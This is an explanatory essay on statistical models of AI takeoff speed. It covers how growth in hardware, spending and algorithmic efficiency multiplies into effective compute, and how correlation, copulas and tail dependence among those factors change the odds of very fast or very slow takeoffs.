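# Correlated growth factors and tail dependence in models of AI takeoff

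## AI progress as a product of growth factors

Many forecasts of AI treat progress as the product of a few growing quantities, usually the money developers spend on computing, the amount of computing a dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms that turn computing into capable systems. Researchers have estimated how fast each of these growth factors has risen. Forecasters extrapolate the three rates and multiply them to estimate how fast AI will improve.

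All three rates are uncertain, so the estimate should come with a range, and the right width for that range depends partly on whether the factors move independently. There is reason to doubt that they do, since much the same capital and many of the same researchers contribute to all three. If a boom speeds them all up and a slump slows them all down, very fast and very slow progress are both more likely than a forecast that treats the factors as independent would suggest. This matters most in models of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from being able to do a modest part of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. A takeoff of a few months would call for quite different preparations from one of a few decades, and assumptions about dependence have the most effect on the estimated probabilities of those extremes.

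### Effective compute

The product of the three factors is effective compute. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Better algorithms let a developer reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. If a new training method cuts the requirement to a third, a developer with the same budget can get results that would have taken three times the operations under the old method, so the developer's effective compute triples. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from the research institute Epoch AI, defines effective compute as physical training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency.

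Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, splits physical compute once more, into money and what the money buys:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

"Software" here means algorithmic efficiency, and "FLOP per dollar" means hardware price-performance. Multiplying FLOP per dollar by dollars spent gives a number of operations, which the software term then scales up. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software.

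*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the same thing as two conversions: hardware converts investment into operations, and algorithms convert operations into performance. In one case it cites, both conversions improved at the same time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. The cost fell at least 200-fold in four years, or about 3.8-fold a year, and this gain is separate from any growth in investment.

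### Orders of magnitude

Products are awkward to reason about, and logarithms turn them into sums. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 10 to get it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms. For this reason forecasters often quote growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, an OOM being a factor of ten. Growth of 1 OOM a year is tenfold growth, and 0.3 OOM is roughly a doubling. In these units Davidson's identity becomes

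g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent on FLOP)

where g stands for growth in OOMs per year. Ordinary percentages do not add up like this. Growth of 50%, 150% and 200% sums to 400%, which would be a fivefold rise, whereas the multipliers themselves, 1.5, 2.5 and 3, have a product of 11.25.

Those three multipliers come from a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop after it reaches human level, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The report puts hardware improvement at about 1.5× a year, growth in investment at about 2.5× and growth in algorithmic efficiency at about 3×.

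| Growth factor | Multiplier per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 1.5× | 0.176 |
| Spending | 2.5× | 0.398 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 0.477 |
| Effective compute | 11.25× | 1.051 |

Treating each of the three rates as a median, so that the factor is as likely to grow faster as slower, turns the table into a small forecasting model, which serves as the running example below. The total of 1.05 OOM a year is also a median if the joint uncertainty about the three rates, measured in OOMs, is symmetric around the table's values. Genewein and colleagues round the annual multiplier of 11.25 down to 10 as a conservative estimate, which lowers the projected total after ten years by a factor of about 3.2.

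### How far the estimates differ

Hardware is the least disputed factor. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, puts growth in price-performance at 1.49× a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.36× to 1.66×). Epoch AI calculated this by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the amount buyers spent on them. Older estimates are similar. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses 1.37× from an earlier edition of the same dashboard, and Pilz and colleagues report a doubling every two years from 2006 to 2021, or 1.41× a year. Recent growth has been uneven, though. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled yearly as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The figures also rely on peak performance from specification sheets, which real workloads may not reach.

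The growth rate of spending is a bit less certain. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×, which is close to the 2.5× in the running example. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs are growing 3.5× a year. The estimates probably differ partly because they cover different periods. Multiplying 3.5× for spending by 1.49× for hardware gives 5.2×, which is consistent with the growth in frontier training compute of about 5× a year since 2020 reported by both Epoch AI and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field. The lower rates, 2.5× and 1.5×, multiply to 3.75×, close to the 4× a year that Genewein and colleagues cite for the past decade. Using 3.5× for spending in the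 running example would raise its total from 11.25× to 15.75× a year, or 1.20 OOM.

The trouble is with algorithms. The figure of 3× has a respectable pedigree: it matches a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues for the pretraining of language models, the first and longest stage of training. But the 95% interval around that estimate, on updated data, runs from 1.5× to 64×. The other estimates don't narrow things down much:

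- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into a rate of 0.92 natural-log points a year, which is about 2.5×. He is mainly after the efficiency of running trained models, so his number is a cousin of the training figure and doesn't measure quite the same thing.
- Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models and found that progress common to all developers had multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Spread evenly over the roughly 1.6 years between the midpoints of their two periods, that is about 3.5× a year.
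- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability scale. Across three model families its estimates run from no progress at all (1×) to 50× a year; among the models with the best algorithms of their time, the central estimate is about 9×.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at how quickly the least compute needed to match an existing capability falls.

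The next table shows what each would do to the running example if hardware stayed at 1.5× and spending at 2.5×.

| Source | Algorithmic efficiency per year | Range | Effective compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× | 9.4× (0.97 OOM) |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5× | none annualized | 13× (1.12 OOM) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9× | 3× to 40× | 34× (1.53 OOM) |
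| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 37.5× (1.57 OOM) |
| MIRI | 60× | see below | 225× (2.35 OOM) |

Missing data explains much of the variation in estimates of algorithmic progress. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and no single benchmark stays useful for long, so analysts fit lines through a handful of models. The choice of average then matters a great deal. MIRI's 60× is a mean over capability levels with subjective weights, while Epoch AI lists the median estimate from the same work as 16×. Epoch AI lists its author's all-things-considered guess as 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Analysts also count gains from better training data and distillation as algorithmic progress. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one and then count only the small model's compute.

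Some improvements help large training runs more than small ones, so part of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training older and newer model designs side by side. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of neural network, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolated to frontier scale, improvements that depend on scale account for most of the gain since 2012. In Tadepalli's breakdown, only about 2.6× of the total 6,930× is independent of scale, or about 9% a year. That figure is uncertain because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the extrapolation runs five orders of magnitude further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a smaller effect of scale, with pretraining progress of 1.5× a year at small scale and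 2.5× a year at the frontier. Even with this smaller effect, the software term would grow more slowly if spending on compute stalled.

### Takeoff times and how forecasters simulate them

A takeoff time is the number of years between two milestones of AI capability, so its meaning depends on which milestones are chosen. Davidson measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would find the automation profitable and could carry it out within a year if they made it a priority. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom instead measures from human-level AI to superintelligence.

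Davidson estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them. He divides the extra effective compute needed to train the more capable AI by the rate at which effective compute grows. His best guess for the extra compute is 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000, though he finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible. In a simplified version that leaves out any contribution from AI itself, effective compute grows by an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, because developers eventually can't keep increasing the share of the world's chips they use for one training run. Four OOMs take 8 years at that rate, and would take 3.8 years at the running example's rate of 1.05 OOMs a year.

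Nobody knows the distance or the speed exactly, so a forecaster needs probabilities over the possible takeoff times, a takeoff distribution. Quantiles are a compact way to describe one. The 10% quantile is the time that the forecaster thinks takeoff has a 10% chance of undercutting; the 50% quantile is the median. The improbable short times make up the fast tail and the improbable long ones the slow tail. The two sides need not look alike. Epoch AI published a model in 2023 of the year in which developers could train AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution, and its 10% quantile was 2025, its median 2029 and its 90% quantile 2084. (That is a distribution over arrival dates, not takeoff times, but quantiles work the same way for both.)

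Such distributions usually come from Monte Carlo simulation. The forecaster gives every uncertain input a probability distribution, draws one random value for each, runs the model with those values and records the result. After thousands of repetitions, the share of results below a given number of years is the estimated probability of a takeoff at least that fast. In the 2023 Epoch AI model, each repetition, or "rollout", draws among other things a growth rate for investment, one for algorithms and a compute requirement. The model then checks, year by year, whether the product of algorithms, investment and hardware has passed the requirement.

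When a simulation draws each input independently, fast growth in spending does not make fast growth in algorithms any more likely in the same draw. Tadepalli makes 200,000 draws to examine whether AI research could keep accelerating on fixed compute, and he draws his six inputs independently, "since they come from unrelated data sources". This is a fair reason to think that the errors in the six measurements are unrelated, but the quantities themselves could still rise and fall together.

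### The argument in four premises

Genewein and colleagues note in a footnote that each factor is uncertain and that the uncertainty compounds, so the overall growth rate could be significantly larger or smaller than their estimate. The footnote does not address whether the factors depend on one another, which can greatly change the odds of an extreme overall rate. If each of the three factors has a one in ten chance of growing exceptionally fast, the chance that all three do so is one in a thousand if they are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. The same applies to exceptionally slow growth. The actual dependence presumably lies between these two cases.

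The case for expecting more very fast and very slow takeoffs than independent draws would produce rests on four premises:

1. AI progress is a product of growth factors. As bookkeeping this is safe, since one can always define software as whatever multiplies physical compute. The premise has to claim more than that: effective compute has to track what AI can do, and each factor has to be a real quantity with a growth rate of its own. The second part is open to doubt if algorithmic gains depend on scale. "Software" also varies between models from the same company, by 41× between the 90th and 10th percentiles in the data of Mertens and colleagues.

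2. The factors share causes. In Davidson's framework rising investment pays for larger training runs, for hardware research and for software research, so a change in investors' mood would reach all three terms. A shared cause could also push factors in opposite directions, for instance if a shortage of chips drove researchers to find better algorithms.

3. The dependence persists in the extremes. Factors can move together in ordinary years and still come apart in extraordinary ones. Ordinary correlation is enough to widen the range of outcomes, but the chance that all three factors reach record growth at once depends on how they behave at the far ends of their distributions, about which a correlation measured in normal times may reveal little.

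4. The step from growth to takeoff time passes the dependence on. Takeoff time is a distance divided by a speed, and the growth factors govern only the speed. If the uncertainty about the distance, anywhere from 1 to 8 OOMs on Davidson's account, is much the larger of the two, then even strong dependence among the factors may barely show in the takeoff distribution.

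## What correlation does to the spread of a product

Shared causes matter to a forecast because they change how the uncertainties about the three growth factors combine. The factors add when expressed in orders of magnitude, so combining their uncertainties is the old statistical problem of working out how uncertain a sum is when its parts are uncertain.

### The variance of a sum

Statisticians usually measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which has the same units as the quantity itself, here OOMs a year. Suppose that in one draw spending grows x faster than its mean and algorithmic efficiency grows y faster than its mean. Their sum is then x + y above its own mean, and the squared distance is

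(x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy

Over many draws, x² and y² average out to the two variances, and xy averages out to the covariance. The covariance is positive when the two factors tend to run high together and low together, and negative when one tends to run high while the other runs low. Three factors make three pairs, so

variance of the sum = the three variances + 2 × (the covariances of the three pairs)

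The correlation of two factors, written ρ, is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. The formula becomes simpler if all n factors have the same standard deviation σ and every pair has the same correlation. There are then n variances of σ² and, counting each pair twice, n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ²:

variance of the sum = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

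Three independent factors therefore have a combined standard deviation of √3 × σ, or 1.73σ, while three perfectly correlated ones have 3σ. The independent factors have a smaller spread because their errors partly cancel. Each factor is equally likely to land above or below its median, so all three land on the same side only one time in four. The rest of the time, one factor offsets the other two. Perfectly correlated factors always land on the same side, so their errors never offset each other.

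Even a weak correlation adds substantial variance when there are many factors, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of factors. With ten factors and ρ = 0.1, the bracket in the formula is 1.9, so the variance nearly doubles. A forecaster who makes a model more detailed by splitting each factor into several parts, then draws those parts independently, can therefore shrink the range of outcomes without having learned anything new.

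### Spreads for the running example

The running example so far has only medians. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.05 OOM a year for hardware, 0.15 for spending and 0.20 for algorithms. These are illustrative round numbers, but published intervals provide a rough check on the first two. If the uncertainty is normal in OOMs, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so Epoch AI's interval for hardware price-performance implies a standard deviation of about 0.026, and Cottier and colleagues' interval for training costs implies about 0.049. Both intervals cover only the error in measuring past growth. The illustrative spreads for hardware and spending are two to three times as wide because future growth may differ from past growth.

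For algorithms, Tadepalli relies mainly on an estimate based on the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The estimate is 3.22× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×, which implies a standard deviation of 0.195. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of roughly 2× to 6× a year for training. An illustrative spread of 0.20 fits both, but it gives the higher estimates almost no probability. Growth of 10× a year would be 2.6 standard deviations above the median, and MIRI's 60× would be 6.5.

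If the factors are independent, the variances add up to 0.0025 + 0.0225 + 0.0400 = 0.0650, and the standard deviation of the total is 0.255. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the covariances add 0.0475 to the variance, and the standard deviation rises to 0.335. If the factors are comonotone, meaning that one draw fixes the rank of all three, the standard deviation of the total is the sum of the individual standard deviations, 0.40. The next table converts these figures into yearly growth in effective compute, assuming normal distributions in OOMs.

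| Dependence | Standard deviation (OOM a year) | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Chance of more than 100× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.255 | 4.3× | 11.25× | 30× | 0.01% |
| Pairwise correlation 0.5 | 0.335 | 3.2× | 11.25× | 40× | 0.23% |
| Comonotone | 0.40 | 2.5× | 11.25× | 51× | 0.9% |

Correlation doesn't change the median of each factor or of their product. Its effect is modest near the median and very large far from it. Raising the correlation from zero to 0.5 roughly doubles the chance of growth above 30× a year, from 4.7% to 10%, but makes growth above 100× more than twenty times as likely. The chance of growth below 2× a year also rises, from 0.16% to 1.3%.

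Most of the widening comes from the correlation between spending and algorithms, which supplies 0.030 of the 0.0475 that the covariances add. Hardware has too small a spread to contribute much. If a forecaster has time to investigate only one correlation, the one between spending and algorithms is the most useful choice.

Uncertainty about algorithms may matter more than correlation. If the standard deviation for algorithms were 0.40, which the disagreement among published estimates could easily justify, the total would be 0.430 with independent factors and 0.522 with a correlation of 0.5. Correlation would then widen the spread by 21%, compared with 32% in the original example, because dependence has the most effect when the factors are about equally uncertain. Doubling the standard deviation for algorithms also widens the spread more than making all three factors perfectly dependent, since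 0.430 exceeds the 0.40 of the comonotone case.

Negative correlation narrows the forecast. If chip shortages gave spending and algorithms a correlation of −0.5 while hardware stayed independent, the variance would fall from 0.065 to 0.035, the standard deviation to 0.187 and the 95th percentile to 23×. With more than two factors, the correlations cannot all be strongly negative. If spending and hardware both tend to move against algorithms, they will tend to move with each other. A correlation shared by every pair of n factors can be as high as 1 but no lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three factors, because a lower value would give the sum of factors with equal variances a negative variance.

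### Unknown rates and yearly shocks

A standard deviation of 0.20 OOM a year could mean that algorithms improve at a steady rate that nobody knows exactly, or that their rate of improvement varies from year to year around a well-known average. The distinction doesn't affect a forecast for a single year, but it greatly affects one over several years.

The formula for n equal factors also covers this case, with years in place of factors. If every year's growth differs from the forecast by the same unknown amount, the years are perfectly correlated, and after T years the standard deviation is T × σ. If each year brings a fresh shock unrelated to the one before, good and bad years partly cancel and the standard deviation is only √T × σ. In the running example the median after ten years is 10.5 OOMs either way, but the 90% intervals are far apart:

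| Source of uncertainty | Independent factors | Pairwise correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown constant rates | 6.3 to 14.7 OOMs | 5.0 to 16.0 OOMs |
| Fresh shocks each year | 9.2 to 11.8 OOMs | 8.8 to 12.3 OOMs |

Whether the growth rates stay constant or are redrawn every year matters more here than whether they are correlated. A simulation that redraws all three rates every year will produce a narrow ten-year forecast, however strongly the factors depend on one another.

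Real forecasts contain both kinds of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how they combine when someone extrapolates the cost of a technology from m years of past changes. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, and leaving aside a correction for having to estimate K, the expected squared error τ years ahead is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

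The τ term represents the shocks that accumulate over the forecast period. The τ²/m term represents the error in the estimated rate, which shrinks as the history gets longer. The two are equal when τ = m, so the unknown rate becomes the larger source of error once the forecast period is longer than the history. This is a problem for AI forecasts because the data series are short. Epoch AI fits its recent hardware trend to twelve quarters of data. By this formula, a forecaster who relied on that trend alone would face more error from the rate than from the shocks after about three years.

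Farmer and Lafond tested the idea on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. Starting from many past dates, they fitted a trend to the previous five yearly changes, extrapolated it up to 20 years ahead and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. Errors grew with the horizon about as predicted, but squared errors were roughly twice as large as independent shocks would produce. To match them, Farmer and Lafond had to let part of each year's shock carry over into the next, which implies a correlation of about 0.45 between neighbouring years. The spread in the lower row of the table above is therefore probably too narrow, at least if AI resembles these technologies. The data cover unit costs, which are a good parallel for hardware but a poorer one for investors' spending.

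### Correlation over time and correlation in belief

Growth factors can be correlated over time or in a forecaster's beliefs. Correlation over time applies to yearly shocks. In a boom year, for example, investors may spend more on chips while laboratories hire more researchers, so both factors grow faster than trend. Two constant growth rates cannot be correlated in this way because neither varies from year to year, but a forecaster's errors about them can still be correlated. A forecaster has correlated beliefs if learning that spending will grow faster than expected would raise their estimate of algorithmic progress, whatever the historical data look like.

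Both kinds of correlation enter the variance formula in the same way, but their contributions grow at different speeds. Over a forecast of T years, the contribution from correlated errors about constant rates grows with T², while the contribution from correlated yearly shocks grows with T. If the two are equal in the first year, correlation in beliefs about the rates adds ten times as much variance to a ten-year forecast as correlation between the shocks.

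*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers an example of a dependence between growth factors that yearly data could miss. Its extrapolations suggest that most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data. If compute grew at a constant rate, yearly data would contain no variation in its growth from which to calculate a correlation, and the factors might seem unrelated. But a forecaster who accepts that the gains depended on scale should pair slow growth in spending with slow algorithmic progress in the same draw.

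Estimates can also become correlated when they are calculated from the same input. Tadepalli draws all his inputs independently, but he uses them to calculate two ratios, one for efficiency and one for capability, and both have the growth of research staff as their denominator. A draw with slow staff growth therefore raises both ratios. In his model, AI research keeps accelerating on fixed compute only if both ratios exceed one. The efficiency ratio exceeds one in 56% of draws and the capability ratio in 85%, so both would exceed one in about 48% of draws if the ratios were independent. In the simulation, both exceeded one in 49% of draws. The shared denominator has so little effect because the growth of research staff is much less uncertain than most of the other inputs.

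Errors can also offset one another when two factors come from splitting a single measurement. Tadepalli estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete grows by 1.93 natural-log points a year, and attributes 46% of that growth to software, with a range of 31% to 71%, and the rest to compute. Software contributes 0.60 points and compute 1.33 at the low end of the range, and 1.37 and 0.56 at the high end, but the total is always 1.93. Tadepalli holds compute fixed and uses only the software part, so uncertainty about the split does affect his result. But someone who drew the two contributions independently and then added them would overstate the uncertainty about the total.

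Hardware and spending have the same relationship. Analysts can estimate the growth of training compute directly, as Epoch AI does. For a given estimate, anyone who has overestimated past growth in spending has probably underestimated past growth in compute per dollar. A forecaster could reasonably believe that these two errors are negatively correlated and also that a future investment boom would speed up both factors. The variance formula uses the net covariance, which can't be estimated from the history of the two growth rates alone.

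### Why the mean rises

Correlation leaves median growth at 11.25× a year, but it does raise mean growth. The reason is that multipliers are lopsided. An outcome 0.3 OOM above the median doubles effective compute and an outcome 0.3 OOM below halves it, and the average of 2 and ½ is 1.25. A wider spread therefore pulls the mean up. For a lognormal quantity, one whose logarithm has a normal distribution, the relation in base-10 units is

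mean = median × 10^(1.15s²)

where s is the standard deviation in OOMs. Mean growth in the running example is 13.4× a year with independent factors, 15.2× with a correlation of 0.5 and 17.2× with comonotone factors. Someone who reports the mean of a simulation will find that correlation raises the headline number as well as the range around it.

Over long periods the mean becomes useless. If growth rates are constant but unknown, ten years of growth in the running example has a standard deviation of 2.55 OOMs even with independent factors, so the mean is about 30 million times the median. Nearly all of that mean comes from outcomes around six standard deviations above the median, where there is no reason to trust a normal distribution. Farmer and Lafond forecast median costs partly because the median does not require an estimate of the variance and because uncertainty about the rate makes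 the expected cost diverge as the horizon lengthens.

### Wider tails and heavier tails

In the running example, correlation widens the tails of the forecast but does not make them heavier. The distribution has more spread but keeps its type. Heavier tails would require a different type of distribution, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls at a fundamentally slower rate. The phrase "fatter tails" can refer to either effect.

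*Tail behavior of sums and differences of log-normal random variables* (Gulisashvili and Tankov, 2016) defines positive quantities as jointly lognormal if their logarithms have a joint normal distribution. The sum of jointly normal quantities is normal whatever their correlations, so the product of jointly lognormal growth factors is lognormal, and correlation changes only the standard deviation of its logarithm. The logarithm has a 0.13% chance of landing more than three standard deviations above its median whether the factors are independent or comonotone, but the standard deviation is larger when they are comonotone, so an equally rare outcome means faster growth.

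Correlation affects products and sums differently. Gulisashvili and Tankov explain that the chance of an extremely large sum of lognormal quantities depends, to a first approximation, only on the quantity with the largest variance. Correlation hardly matters there, because one enormous component is enough to make the sum enormous. It does matter for extremely small sums, which require every component to be small at once. In a product, both tails depend on the full variance, including all the covariances. Intuitions from adding up many companies' investments may therefore mislead a forecaster who is multiplying investment by hardware and algorithms.

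Heavier tails can come from not knowing the variance. When Farmer and Lafond estimate K from only five yearly changes, their forecast errors follow a Student t distribution, because with so little data they may have badly underestimated K. This distribution's tails fall off more slowly than a normal distribution's. They found little evidence of heavy tails in the technologies themselves. Even so, if the logarithm of a multiplier follows a Student t distribution, the mean of the multiplier is infinite.

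Uncertainty about the correlation has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks the three factors are equally likely to be independent or comonotone. The average of the two variances, 0.065 and 0.16, is 0.1125, which is also the variance for a fixed correlation of 0.5. This forecast therefore has the same median and standard deviation as one that fixes the correlation at 0.5, but different tails. It makes growth above 30× a year slightly less likely (9.5% against 10.2%) and growth above 100× almost twice as likely (0.45% against 0.23%). A simulation with one fixed correlation would miss this difference, even if that correlation were right on average.

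All these figures are based on the assumption that the factors' logarithms are jointly normal, which also determines how often the factors reach their extremes together. A different copula (the part of a joint distribution that describes dependence) could change the odds that all three factors grow exceptionally fast at once, even with the same standard deviations and correlations.

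## Tail dependence and how it differs from correlation

Correlation averages over all outcomes, most of which are unexceptional. To study extreme outcomes, statisticians separate the dependence between variables from each variable's own distribution.

### Copulas

A value's rank is the probability that the variable falls at or below it, so a growth rate at its median has rank 0.5. A copula is the joint distribution of the ranks. For two factors, the copula C(u, v) is the probability that the first has a rank of at most u and the second a rank of at most v. It equals uv if the factors are independent, and the smaller of u and v if they are comonotone, meaning that they always have the same rank.

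Sklar's theorem, published in 1959, connects copulas to ordinary distributions. If F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the distributions of the three factors and F is their joint distribution, then some copula C satisfies

F(x, y, z) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y), F₃(z))

Conversely, any copula combined with any three distributions gives a valid joint distribution. A forecaster can therefore decide how uncertain each factor is before deciding how the factors depend on each other. A simulation draws three ranks from the copula and converts each into a growth rate. In the running example, a rank of 0.95 for algorithms becomes 0.477 + 1.645 × 0.20 = 0.81 OOM a year.

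Geenens (2023), in *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)*, warns that this separation requires continuous variables. If one input is a yes-or-no event, such as whether a new training paradigm arrives, many copulas fit the same joint distribution, and measures of dependence calculated from them vary with the event's probability. Growth rates are continuous, so the problem arises only when a model also includes discrete events.

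A copula depends only on ranks, so converting OOMs into multipliers leaves it unchanged, but the conversion can change the correlation a lot. Embrechts, Hofert and Wang (2016) recall in *Bernoulli and Tail-Dependence Compatibility* that insurers in the 1990s asked researchers how to construct two lognormal variables with a correlation of 0.5, when the standard deviations of their natural logarithms are 1 and 4. No such pair exists, since even comonotone variables with those distributions have a correlation of only 0.014. A few enormous values of the more variable one dominate the calculation.

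The running example has the same problem over long periods. If growth rates are constant but unknown, the standard deviation after ten years is 0.5 OOMs for hardware and 1.5 OOMs for spending. If the two are comonotone, the correlation between their OOMs is 1, but the correlation between their ten-year multipliers is about 0.08. Someone who calculated only the second correlation might conclude that the factors were almost unrelated.

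### The tail dependence coefficients

The upper tail dependence coefficient of two factors, λ_U, starts from a conditional probability. Given that one factor is above its 95th percentile, how likely is the other to be above its own 95th percentile? The coefficient is the limit of that probability as the percentile q rises towards 100%:

λ_U = limit, as q → 1, of P(X above its q-quantile, given Y above its q-quantile)

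The lower coefficient, λ_L, is the same limit for values below the q-quantile as q falls to 0. In terms of the copula,

λ_U = limit of (1 − 2q + C(q, q)) / (1 − q) as q → 1

λ_L = limit of C(q, q) / q as q → 0

Both coefficients lie between 0 and 1. For independent factors, the conditional probability is 1 − q, which shrinks to zero as q approaches 1. For comonotone factors, it is always 1. The two coefficients can differ, which matters for takeoff if booms spread across all the factors more reliably than slumps do, or the reverse.

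### Normal and t copulas

Most simulations that include correlation use the Gaussian copula, which is the dependence structure of a joint normal distribution. To sample from it, a program draws correlated normal numbers and keeps only their ranks. This copula has zero tail dependence in both the upper and lower tails for any correlation below 1. *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* traces this result to *Bivariate extreme statistics, I* (Sibuya, 1960), which found the general condition for zero tail dependence and applied it to normal variables.

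Suppose spending growth and algorithmic progress have a correlation of 0.5, and spending growth is three standard deviations above its median. The best guess for algorithmic progress is then 1.5 standard deviations above its median, with a remaining uncertainty of 0.87 standard deviations. To match spending growth, algorithmic progress would have to exceed that best guess by another 1.5 standard deviations. This gap grows in proportion to how far spending growth is above its median, while the remaining uncertainty stays at 0.87, so algorithmic progress matches more extreme spending growth less and less often.

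The t copula behaves differently. A program draws correlated normal numbers as before, then divides all of them by one shared random number. When the shared number happens to be small, every factor moves far from its median at once. A parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how variable the shared number is, and as ν rises the t copula approaches the Gaussian. Malevergne and Sornette, in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, give its tail dependence as

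λ = 2 × P(T > √((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

where T has a Student t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, the square root is 1.29 and the coefficient is 0.25. It is still 0.08 when ρ = 0, since the shared divisor affects even uncorrelated factors. (In that case one factor is as likely to be extremely low as extremely high when the other is extremely high, so their product gains less than the coefficient might suggest.)

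The next table compares these copulas with a mixture in which the factors are either comonotone or independent, with equal probability. Each entry is the probability that one factor is beyond the stated percentile, given that another is.

| Copula | 95th | 99th | 99.9th | One in a million | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | 24.4% | 12.9% | 5.4% | 0.45% | 0 |
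| t, ρ = 0.5, ν = 4 | 34% | 29% | 26% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Mixture | 52.5% | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50% | 0.5 |

Under the Gaussian copula, the probability that one variable is extreme when the other is extreme falls slowly towards zero as the threshold rises. Meanwhile, joint extremes become more common relative to independence. They are nearly five times as common at the 95th percentile, about thirteen times at the 99th, 54 times at the 99.9th, and about 4,500 times at one in a million. Malevergne and Sornette stress that a tail dependence coefficient of zero doesn't make the tails independent.

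### Measures for the cases in between

Because the coefficient is zero for both the Gaussian copula and true independence, statisticians also measure how quickly joint extremes die out. In 1997 Ledford and Tawn proposed one such measure, which Engelke, Opitz and Wadsworth (2018), in *Extremal dependence of random scale constructions*, call the residual tail dependence coefficient, η. If p is the chance that one factor is beyond its threshold, the chance that both are is roughly

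p^(1/η)

multiplied by a term that changes slowly with p. Independent factors have η = 0.5, which gives p². Factors with tail dependence have η = 1, so joint extremes become rare only as fast as single ones do. Values between 0.5 and 1 describe factors that are positively associated at their extremes and still have a tail dependence coefficient of zero.

*Tails of weakly dependent random vectors* (Tankov, 2014) extends the idea to any number of variables and to thresholds of unequal rarity, using a "weak tail dependence function". For two factors with a Gaussian copula and equally rare thresholds, the function equals (1 + ρ)/2. At a correlation of 0.5 this is 0.75, so joint extremes fall off roughly as p^1.33. For three such factors with pairwise correlations of 0.5, it equals 2/3, so triple extremes fall off as p^1.5, compared with p³ under independence.

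This rate is more useful to a forecaster than knowing only that the Gaussian copula has no tail dependence. The rate alone doesn't give the probability, though, because the slowly changing term matters at any threshold anyone would plan for. For the chance that all three factors land in their top 1%, the formula p^1.5 gives 0.1%, but the actual figure for the Gaussian copula is 0.037%.

### The same correlations with different tails

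The mixture is the earlier forecast that gives equal weight to independent and comonotone factors. Each factor keeps its normal distribution because the coin toss affects only how the factors' ranks line up. Every pairwise correlation is 0.5, so total growth has the same variance as under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5. The two differ in tail dependence, which is 0.5 for the mixture and zero for the Gaussian copula.

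Growth of 2.09 OOMs a year is 1.04 above the median. If the factors are comonotone, that is 2.6 standard deviations, and the probability of exceeding that growth rate is 0.47%. If they are independent, it is 4.1 standard deviations, and the probability is 0.002%. The mixture's probability is the average of the two, 0.24%.

| Total growth above | Independent | Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | Mixture | Comonotone |
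|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 OOM a year (40×) | 1.6% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 8.5% |
| 1.83 OOM a year (68×) | 0.11% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
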